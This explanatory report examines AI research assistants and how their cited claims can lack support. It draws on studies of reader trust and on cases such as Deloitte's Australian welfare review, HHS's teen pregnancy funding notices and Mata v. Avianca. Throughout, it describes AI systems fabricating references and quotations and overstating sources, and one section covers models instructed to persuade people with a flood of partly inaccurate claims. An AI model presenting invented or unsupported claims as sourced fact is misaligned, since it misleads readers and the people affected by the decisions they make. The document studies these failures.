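# Acceptable error rates for AI research assistants and the harm done by unsupported claims

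## What AI research assistants do and how their claims can lack support

An AI research assistant takes a question, searches for sources, reads them and writes an answer or report with citations. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text how to produce similar text. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic each offer one, usually under the name "deep research". According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the launch version could draw on hundreds of online sources and took 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report. OpenAI built it for people who work in finance, science, policy and engineering, and for shoppers comparing cars or furniture.

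The citations in these reports are supposed to let readers check the work. However, the sources cited for some claims do not support them, and other claims have no support in any source.

### From question to report

The user sees only part of the process. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the desired outcome and can restrict the search to chosen websites or files. ChatGPT then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. While the research runs, the user can follow it, interrupt it and change its focus. The user then receives a report with citations, a list of the sources used and a history of the steps.

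Many systems divide the work among several agents, which are language models running with their own instructions and tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how this works for its model Claude. A lead agent analyses the question, writes a plan and saves it separately, because the system cuts off the agent's working text beyond 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then starts several subagents and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results, searches again and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough information, the system passes the draft and the documents to a separate citation agent, which works out where the citations belong.

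In this design, the system has to match a source to a sentence that already exists, whereas a person writing a paper often has the source open while writing.

Other systems attach citations earlier. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) analyzed three open-source assistants and found the same roles in each. A searcher condenses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. Several agents may reword a fact before it reaches the reader. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citation can go wrong at each handover.

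### Claims, citations and support

A claim is one statement in a report that someone can check on its own. The sentence "The trial enrolled 412 adults and ended in 2020" contains two claims. Headings, open questions and pure opinions contain none. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check such reports, found that a report can hold hundreds of claims and that one difficult claim can take an expert hours to check. The study counts a whole sentence as failed if any part of it fails.

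*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as a pair (s, a), where s is a factual statement and a is a retrieved document that supports s. In a real report, the cited document may not support the statement, so a verifier, meaning the person or model that judges the claim, has to check.

The usual test for support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's month of release, November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but the statement passes because a reader can easily work it out from the dates.

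The verifier has to read a claim in its context, since "he was 25 years old" can't be interpreted without knowing who he was and what time is meant. Some inferences also require outside knowledge as well as arithmetic. A passage with the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) supports a total of 558 minutes for *The Lord of the Rings* only if the reader knows that those three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues don't specify how confident a verifier must be, so two careful verifiers can disagree.

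### Support and truth

By design, the "according to" test does not check whether the source is right. A claim can be supported or unsupported, and true or false, and all four combinations occur. The examples in this table are invented, except for the date of Harrison's album, which is real.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | A report dates the album to November 1968 and cites an encyclopedia article that gives that date. | A report dates the album to 1967 and cites a fan page that gives 1967 by mistake. |
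| Unsupported | A report dates the album to November 1968 and cites an article about Harrison's childhood that never mentions the album. | A report dates the album to 1971 and cites the encyclopedia article, which gives 1968. |

A claim can be supported by its source and still be false if the assistant faithfully copies the source's error. Huang and colleagues found an example in which a report claimed that some researchers propose training special models to score long texts, citing a 2025 paper. The paper does describe other researchers' earlier work this way, but that work used existing language models as judges and trained no special model. An automatic verifier passed the claim, and a human expert caught the error.

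Huang and colleagues check claims against the wider literature because a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for comparing research reports, judges citations and facts separately. Its verifier uses only the originally cited documents to judge whether a citation supports a claim, and all the available evidence to judge whether the claim is true. A citation that doesn't support its claim therefore fails even if another source confirms the claim.

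An unsupported claim is a problem even when it is true, because the reader cannot tell it from a false one without doing the research again. A bad citation also does not reliably indicate a bad answer. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built from unsolved biomedical questions, found no detectable association between citing the wrong paper and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, although it could not show that the two are independent.

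### Six kinds of failure

Suppose a report contains this invented sentence: "Adults with chronic insomnia who took an eight-week online therapy course fell asleep 19 minutes sooner, on average, than adults on a waiting list (Moreau and Lindqvist 2021)." The sentence can lack support in at least six ways, listed below roughly from easiest to hardest to notice.

An assistant may cite a paper that Moreau and Lindqvist never wrote. A few minutes with a library catalogue will usually expose a fabricated reference like this. Models can also invent other details, and in *OpenBioRQ*, most of the items that the model GLM-5.1 made up were clinical trial registration numbers.

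Even if a cited paper exists, its bibliographic details may be wrong. The citation may give the wrong year, or a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) that leads to an unrelated article. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, cite a check by Rao and Callison-Burch of bibliographic records across 931 papers, in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate field. Often this is only a nuisance, because readers can still find the paper by its title.

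Misattribution is more serious. The cited paper is real and its details are right, but it is a survey of how doctors diagnose insomnia and does not include a therapy course. The reader has to open the paper to discover this. According to one report in Huang and colleagues' study, the 2024 PILLAR trial found that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The report cited a company press release that covers other studies and mentions neither the trial nor the figure. The trial was not due to finish until December 2025. Other studies had found similar preferences, so the claim looks reasonable to anyone who knows the field.

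Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, usefully distinguish misattribution from fabrication. A claim is misattributed when the cited document doesn't support it, even if another document that the assistant retrieved does. It is fabricated when nothing the assistant retrieved supports it. A fabricated claim in this sense may well cite a real paper.

Checking that a link works and leads to a relevant page does not show that the page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 language models and found that they consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three qualities it measured.

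Overstatement is harder still to notice, because the cited paper is the right one. The report might read "online therapy cures insomnia", when Moreau and Lindqvist measured minutes to fall asleep in one group of patients over eight weeks. A reader has to compare the wording of the claim with that of the finding to see the difference. Human authors also overstate their sources. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that used three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies". One of the cited studies had only counted how many groups other researchers used, from 1 to 96, and recommended nothing. The researchers who did that count later went through 205 articles that referred to their study and found that about half had treated its description as a recommendation.

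A claim can also appear with no source at all. If the insomnia sentence has no citation, a reader may assume that the citation two sentences later covers it. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish several reasons a sentence may lack a citation: the research note behind it never had one, the note's citation was lost in drafting, or the model made the sentence up. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the text alone. Huang and colleagues point out that automatic checks that compare each claim with its cited source skip such sentences because there is no source to compare.

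When a report omits contrary evidence, only a reader who knows the literature or searches it afresh will notice. The sentence about insomnia is accurate and correctly cited, but a trial five times as large found no effect. Sometimes the assistant never found the larger trial, and sometimes it found the trial but left it out. Zhan and colleagues took the passages that six assistants had retrieved, grouped them by meaning, and looked at which groups went unused. Among passages of similar relevance, all six assistants ignored small groups more often than large ones, and they drew disproportionately on what they had found early. Zhan and colleagues did not sort the passages by which side of a question they favoured, but a lone dissenting study would probably form a small group.

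### How well models recognise misrepresentation

*How Are Citations Wrong?* divides misattribution and overstatement more finely, into nine types of error. It covers only real documents that fail to support the sentence citing them, so it excludes fabricated references, missing citations and omissions. Liu and colleagues found at least one published example of every type except the catch-all "other". In one example, a sentence about organic materials in electronic devices cited a study of moth pheromones.

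They then assembled 1,453 citations, mostly from machine-learning research, and paired each with the passage that should support it. Of these, 504 are correct. The other 949 are mostly deliberate distortions, and each has a label and a written explanation. Eight language models received the citing sentence, the passage and the definitions, and had to pick a label. The table applies each type of error to the insomnia sentence and gives the range of the eight models' F1 scores when they reasoned before answering. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses errors of a type or reports them where there are none.

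| Type of error | The insomnia sentence with this error | Citations in the dataset | F1, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | "The course costs less than sleeping pills" (the paper has nothing on cost) | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Numeric error | "... fell asleep 29 minutes sooner" | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | "... fell asleep no sooner" | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Tortured phrase | "Adults with persistent un-sleep ..." | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
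| Entity error | "Adults with sleep apnoea ..." | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Over-generalization | "Online therapy helps people fall asleep sooner" | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | "Women over 60 with chronic insomnia ..." | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | "... fell asleep 19 minutes sooner and missed less work" (the paper has nothing on work) | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | An error that fits none of the types above | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

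The models did best when the passage had nothing to do with the claim, which is the case for nearly half of the wrong citations. They did badly on claims that were slightly too broad, slightly too narrow or only partly supported, where a human reader would most want help. Reasoning before answering raised the average score across all ten labels by 13 points out of 100, with large gains on claims that were too broad or too narrow.

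Some of the mistakes have more to do with how strict the standard is than with misunderstanding the text. Qwen-3.6-Plus noticed that a sentence had "device learning" where the passage had "machine learning", called it a minor typo and marked the citation correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated that a new dataset had 278 more annotations than an older one, and accepted "300 more" as a reasonable approximation. The annotators counted that as a numeric error. Many readers would agree with the model, and anyone who sets a standard for support has to decide how much rounding to allow.

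Liu and colleagues also merged the nine types into a single "incorrect" label and reported average F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.97 for telling wrong citations from correct ones. These averages are inconsistent with the other scores. Merging the error types cannot change a model's score on correct citations, and no model scored above 0.86 on those, so the average over the two labels could not exceed 0.93. The scores of 0.78 to 0.86 on correct citations are safer to rely on, but even they come from a fairly easy setting, since each model received the relevant passage instead of having to find it in a long document.

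### Why a model writes claims it has no evidence for

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to how models learn. The first stage of training adjusts a model until its output resembles its training text. The model rarely gets spelling and grammar wrong because they follow patterns that recur constantly. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text hardly mentions a person's birthday, one date is as plausible as another, and the model can put any of them into a well-formed sentence. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

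Their mathematical argument rests on a comparison between writing and judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The rate at which the model writes errors is then at least roughly twice the rate at which it sorts statements wrongly:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

The bound holds when possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates) and when the model's probabilities fit its training text reasonably well. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

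Later training reduces such errors but doesn't remove them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this is partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Their analysis also covers models that can search, though these have less need to guess. When a search finds nothing but the outline calls for a figure, the model can still make up a plausible one. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that deep research sometimes invented facts, could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

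## How unsupported claims mislead readers

Readers would catch most unsupported claims if they read every source, but hardly anyone does, and citations tend to raise trust in an answer whether or not people look at them. Almost all the evidence comes from chatbots and search summaries, whose answers run from a few sentences to a few hundred words, so it may not fully apply to research reports of many pages.

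### Citations and trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers were at most three sentences long. Participants were randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations per answer, shown as small numbers that displayed a web address when hovered over. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search on the answer itself, while others saw addresses from searches on earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about tax.

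Answers without citations averaged 7.73, answers with one averaged 8.10 and answers with five averaged 8.17. The gap between one and five could easily be due to chance. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations added 0.39 points. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than those with none.

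Ding and colleagues' numbers don't establish their conclusion that even random citations raise trust. They report no test of whether the 0.13 differs from zero. Their one direct comparison covers only random citations that participants had checked, and answers with those citations scored slightly below uncited ones (7.55 against 7.73), though this gap could also be chance. The regression also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten, so the estimates look more precise than they are. A safer reading is that citations raise trust a little and obviously irrelevant ones lose about two thirds of that advantage.

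Real assistants usually cite pages that look relevant, rarely random ones, and readers seem to have more trouble with the relevant-looking pages. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks through a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the better answer. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Answers with more supporting citations won more often (coefficient 0.29), and so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). In both cases, one extra unit on the study's normalised scale multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 1.3. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

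These are correlations, and voting for an answer is not the same as believing it. Longer answers also won more often, and they have room for more citations, both relevant and irrelevant. Still, if voters had been checking sources, answers with irrelevant citations should have received fewer votes, and there is no sign that they did.

Smaller studies had similar findings. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants chose which of two answers from a system that retrieves sources seemed more trustworthy, then chose again after seeing an added explanation. Their choices did not always match the quality of the answers. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot inside a web browser. Citations made them trust the answers more but did not make them feel a need to check. When they did check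 facts, they often went to the same sources the assistant had used, which would not reveal errors in those sources.

Citations can also help readers judge claims. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a citation on a claim about a dataset opened a small window with the steps and results of the analysis, so readers didn't have to search a long document for the evidence. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and wrong claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. The kind of support also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compared ways of helping people check data that an AI tool had extracted from documents, found that explanations written by a language model made people less likely to detect errors.

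### How often readers open the sources

The best figures on everyday use come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

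Google called the study's methodology flawed and its searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The study has limits. Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, and it recorded only the first three sources in each, so it missed clicks on any others. Long searches and questions trigger summaries more often than short searches, so part of the gap between 8% and 15% may come from the type of search. Correcting for these limits would probably still leave the 1% figure small. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same percentages, apparently from the same data, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

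Someone who only wants a shop's opening hours has little reason to open a source, so search data may understate how much people check when an answer matters to them. Chatbot studies find more checking, though still not much:

| Study | Participants | How often they looked at sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 197 people who saw citations | Passed the mouse over a citation in 9.8% of answers; 42% of people did so at least once |
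| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) | Users of several chatbots | Below 25% on every chatbot; highest on ChatGPT, with about 22% hovering and 12% clicking |
| *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) | 394 US adults using different source layouts | Most did not click through to the sources |

Hovering over a link can reveal a wildly irrelevant address but not an overstatement, so the share of readers who would catch the subtler failures is lower than these figures.

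In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because they checked when they already had doubts. Finding a random citation did not noticeably lower their trust in the answers that followed. But checking did help in an experiment by Kim and colleagues, reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Sources made people more confident in AI answers, and those who verified the sources were better at telling when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on wrong ones.

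Experts also take references on trust. Of the 30 peer reviewers surveyed in *GhostCite* (2026), 77% said they do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. The peer reviewers interviewed in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) also tended to assume citations were sound until something made them doubt it. One said that finding a mistake would change their view of the paper. Both samples are small, and people may describe their own habits inaccurately.

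People who use deep research tools might check citations more than chatbot users do, since they wait up to half an hour for a report and may need it for work. But they might also check a smaller share of them because there are so many. *Cited but Not Verified* warns that working links to relevant pages may create a false sense of trust, but it tested AI systems, not readers.

### Length and confident wording

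Readers who don't open the sources can judge a claim only from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's text whether its answers are correct, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with the explanations it gave by default, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

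For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, readers had given the right one the higher probability 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' explanations left out much of this information about which answers were likely to be right.

Readers also overestimated the accuracy of the exam answers. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of the exam questions right, probably fewer than people expect from everyday use.

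In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations of different lengths. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made readers more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words. Short ones made them more confident than an answer with only a phrase such as "I am sure". The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase, which is no real difference. It is unknown whether the effect of length keeps growing over a report of several thousand words.

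Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% did little better than the rest. For GPT-3.5, they ranked the answers correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for the rest. The participants were members of the public rating themselves on subjects such as high-school physics, so this is weak evidence about how specialists would do in their own field.

After reading the explanations, participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

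Other studies find that people judge polished or longer answers more favourably. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators spotted fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. On the website run by Miroyan and colleagues, longer answers won more votes, although the effect was less than half as large for simple factual questions.

### Many facts, some of them false

A research report contains many specific facts, and an experiment on political persuasion suggests that the number of facts alone has an effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no such conversation.

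The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

The extra facts were often worse. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would do:

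| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than the accurate ones. For a given total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it also became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that people respond to how much information they get and don't discount the part that is wrong.

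Research assistants don't normally have instructions to persuade, political opinions differ from beliefs about facts, and reports are written rather than conversational. However, the experiment also included 200-word written messages. Conversation was more persuasive than the written message by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points.

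### Wording that admits uncertainty

Readers respond to expressions of doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose in that order. The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In that subset, readers' estimates were closer to the true accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this result is a simulation from selected ratings, and no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence throughout. The participants' own answers also didn't improve, because they knew which answers to doubt but not what to put in their place. A reader of a research report has more options, such as opening the source or leaving the claim out.

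The effect of a hedge depends largely on whether it is attached to a claim that is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) had people work with a model and accept or reject its contributions turn by turn. One version hedged exactly the turns that were wrong. Another placed hedges using a measure of the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of them landed on wrong turns. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of turn.

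| Who placed the hedges | Kind of turn | Accepted without hedging | Accepted with hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Wrong, with a hedge | 59% | 34% |
| Researchers | Correct, no hedge | 79% | 74% |
| Model | Wrong, with a hedge | 57% | 41% |
| Model | Correct, with a hedge by mistake | 87% | 49% |
| Model | Wrong, no hedge | 56% | 62% |

Only the first change was statistically significant, but the others suggest that misplaced hedges made people less likely to accept correct answers, at least as much as well-placed hedges did for wrong ones. Even when the hedges were placed perfectly, people still accepted a third of the errors, and no real system can place them perfectly.

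A general warning helps readers even less, since it applies to every sentence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, lists a randomised trial titled "'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail". The review also describes a study in which 77 people did everyday tasks with a model whose answers had plausible false information planted in them. Those who relied on it most often copied whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over a false statement but then accepted it.

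### After a correction

A false claim can keep shaping people's reasoning even after an explicit retraction, which psychologists call the "continued influence effect". According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a bare retraction is often not enough, because people need another explanation to fill the gap. Suppose a report wrongly says that a drug trial stopped because of side effects. A correction will probably work better if it gives the real reason, such as a lack of money. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, which found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but do not eliminate it.

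In one recent experiment, correcting a model's false claims more than reversed their effect on belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model argued for a conspiracy theory and raised participants' belief in it by about 13 points. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted each false claim the first had made. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

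Few corrections come straight after the false claims, reach the people who read them and answer every point, as this one did. A reader who has already used a faulty report may hear of the correction months later or never. Without a correction, some of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion remained a month after the conversations with GPT-4o. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that conversations with a chatbot weakened false beliefs but built no lasting skill at recognising new ones.

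### Whom readers blame

When readers discover an error, they partly blame the source that the assistant misrepresented. Ipsos studied this in news for the BBC in 2025. The research was published alongside EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which public broadcasters found that assistants routinely misrepresent news. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a notice from a broadcasters' trade body, reports that just over a third of UK adults trust AI to produce accurate news summaries. Ipsos' *AI Grows Up* reports that when people find mistakes, their trust falls significantly, and they blame the government, regulators and news organisations as well as the assistant.

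*Generative AI and Audiences*, by Ipsos, describes a separate survey of 2,000 UK adults about AI in the media. While 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI, people still hold media brands directly responsible. If readers of research reports react the same way, a scientist could lose credibility when an assistant misquotes their paper.

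## What happens when unsupported claims reach official reports and courts

A false claim in a government report or court filing can affect people who never read the document, and its author may have to repay a client or answer to a judge. The cases below include only those that somebody noticed and made public, so they don't show how often false claims reach these documents. In some cases, nobody has established that AI produced the false citations.

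### Deloitte's review of Australian welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. In December 2024 the government hired the consultancy Deloitte to review it for A$439,000 (about US$290,000), according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). As Austaxpolicy explained, the review focused on whether the software's rules could be traced back to the law and government policy. ACOSS's *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report*, a statement from an advocacy group that wants the system scrapped, reports that Deloitte could not give assurance that the system operated lawfully.

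The first sign of trouble was a list of "formatting issues" in the footnotes, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations sent Deloitte on 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due. The link in footnote 1 led to an error page, and a link in footnote 9 was also broken. Links to genuine sources also break, so this didn't prove that the references were false, but it was a reason to look them up. The department published the report on 14 August, according to its statement in Region.

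The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Christopher Rudge, an academic, identified the errors as hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a language model. When a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns, the department told Deloitte that the allegations were serious and asked for a response by the end of the day.

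Deloitte admitted using generative AI and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations would not reveal the amount, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). In an October apology letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". By then a new version of the report had replaced the original, with what the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) calls "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department published another corrected version on 3 February 2026, so the first corrections had apparently missed some errors.

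The department maintained that the substance of the review was intact, and the recommendations did not change. A critic quoted by RealKM replied that nobody can trust recommendations based on a flawed method that Deloitte did not originally disclose.

The department has the better case on the main finding, because Deloitte reached it by comparing software with policy, which doesn't depend on academic papers. It is also consistent with a narrower investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which found shortly before the review came out that agencies were cancelling payments under the framework unlawfully. Still, the critic has a point about trust. Outsiders can look up a footnote but can't repeat Deloitte's analysis of the software, so if the parts they can check turn out to be false, they have less reason to believe the rest. In a review of whether a system is lawful, inventing a quotation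 from a judge is also a worse error than citing a paper that doesn't exist.

In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *TechRadar* that a publication on AI by KPMG, another large consultancy, was full of hallucinations. The article also included a warning from the AI-detection company GPTZero that hallucinated citations were becoming more common. The same month, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collected five incidents in which AI hallucinations had embarrassed governments, including South Africa's.

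### The US health department's teen pregnancy policy

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds local programmes that aim to prevent teenage pregnancy. In June 2026 it issued new funding conditions that would require every programme to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as a clear understanding of how a healthy body functions. Within 72 hours HHS also cancelled most of the existing grants, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* by Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented some of the organisations that sued.

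The funding notices had seven footnotes on body literacy. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked up each one and described the results in a sworn declaration. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) lists them:

| Footnotes | What Talmor found |
|---|---|
| 2 | The articles do not exist. |
| 3 | The authors are real, but the named journals never published the articles. The authors had published work with similar titles elsewhere. |
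| 2 | Talmor did not challenge these. |

The similar articles did not support HHS's claims either. One covered sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex. Another reviewed family planning methods that track fertility, but HHS had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Crosscheck later writes that five of the seven footnotes "were not real". This overstates its own list, since three of the five seem to be garbled references to real articles.

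In August the federal judge Christopher Cooper granted part of the plaintiffs' request. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. In the accompanying opinion, Cooper called the false references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". HHS had not defended them, according to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026). HHS had argued that it was too early in the case to discuss the policy's merits fully.

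The order came too late to prevent some of the damage. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, one of the plaintiffs, had already laid off ten people. King County in Washington State had stopped enrolling participants in a study of a programme for young men in the legal and child-welfare systems. Common Dreams reported that Cooper did not reinstate the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million. The plaintiffs then asked the court to hold the funds, and Georgetown Law's list of filings shows the two sides still arguing about this in mid-September. However, these losses came from the policy and the cancellations, and HHS might have done the same thing without any footnotes.

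HHS had a similar problem a year earlier with the "MAHA Report", an assessment of children's health led by the health secretary. HealthDay (2026) recalls that *The Washington Post* examined the report, whose first version had 522 scientific footnotes. At least 21 of them linked to dead pages, and several cited studies did not exist.

### When a false citation undermines a conclusion

Authors who have to correct their footnotes often say that their findings still stand. A reader can test this by deleting every claim that depends on a false citation and checking whether the remaining evidence supports the conclusion. Deloitte's main finding probably passes this test, because Deloitte had examined the software directly.

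HHS's policy fails because HHS needed proof that the approach worked and did not have it. Congress set aside 75% of the programme's money for "replicating programs that have been proven effective through rigorous evaluation", but HHS acknowledged in its own notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Without the five bad footnotes, only two general references remained.

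But the policy would probably have failed even if all seven footnotes had been accurate. The law requires evaluations of a particular programme, and studies that say something favourable about body literacy don't meet that requirement. Cooper also relied on the plaintiffs' evidence that teaching abstinence alone is generally ineffective, which HHS had not rebutted, and on Congress's intent to fund a range of approaches. News reports that lead with the fake studies, as HealthDay's does, can give the impression that those studies decided the case, when the larger problem was that HHS had no adequate evidence.

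A false citation does the most harm when the argument depends on the claim it is cited for and nothing else supports that claim. If a report cites an invented paper for a fact that three genuine papers confirm, replacing the reference is enough, but if the invented paper is the only evidence that a treatment works, the recommendation to use that treatment must also be withdrawn.

Deleting the known errors can still give too favourable a result, because false citations may be most common where evidence is scarce. Crosscheck points out that HHS's false citations appeared where the law required evidence and none existed. This would fit Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why models guess when they lack evidence. One case is weak evidence for such a pattern, particularly as nobody has shown how HHS produced the notices. But if the pattern holds generally, false citations will tend to accompany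 the claims with the least other support.

A document with known errors may also contain others, since the same people and tools usually produced the rest of it. Deloitte's report, for example, needed a second correction four months after the first. An author who says the findings stand should be able to show that someone has rechecked the claims behind them, including those with no reported errors.

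### Counting invented cases in court

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, so an invented decision can leave an argument unsupported. The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York in 2023. The judge attached a copy of one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, then imported its full text with working links, some of which led to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer over invented cases.

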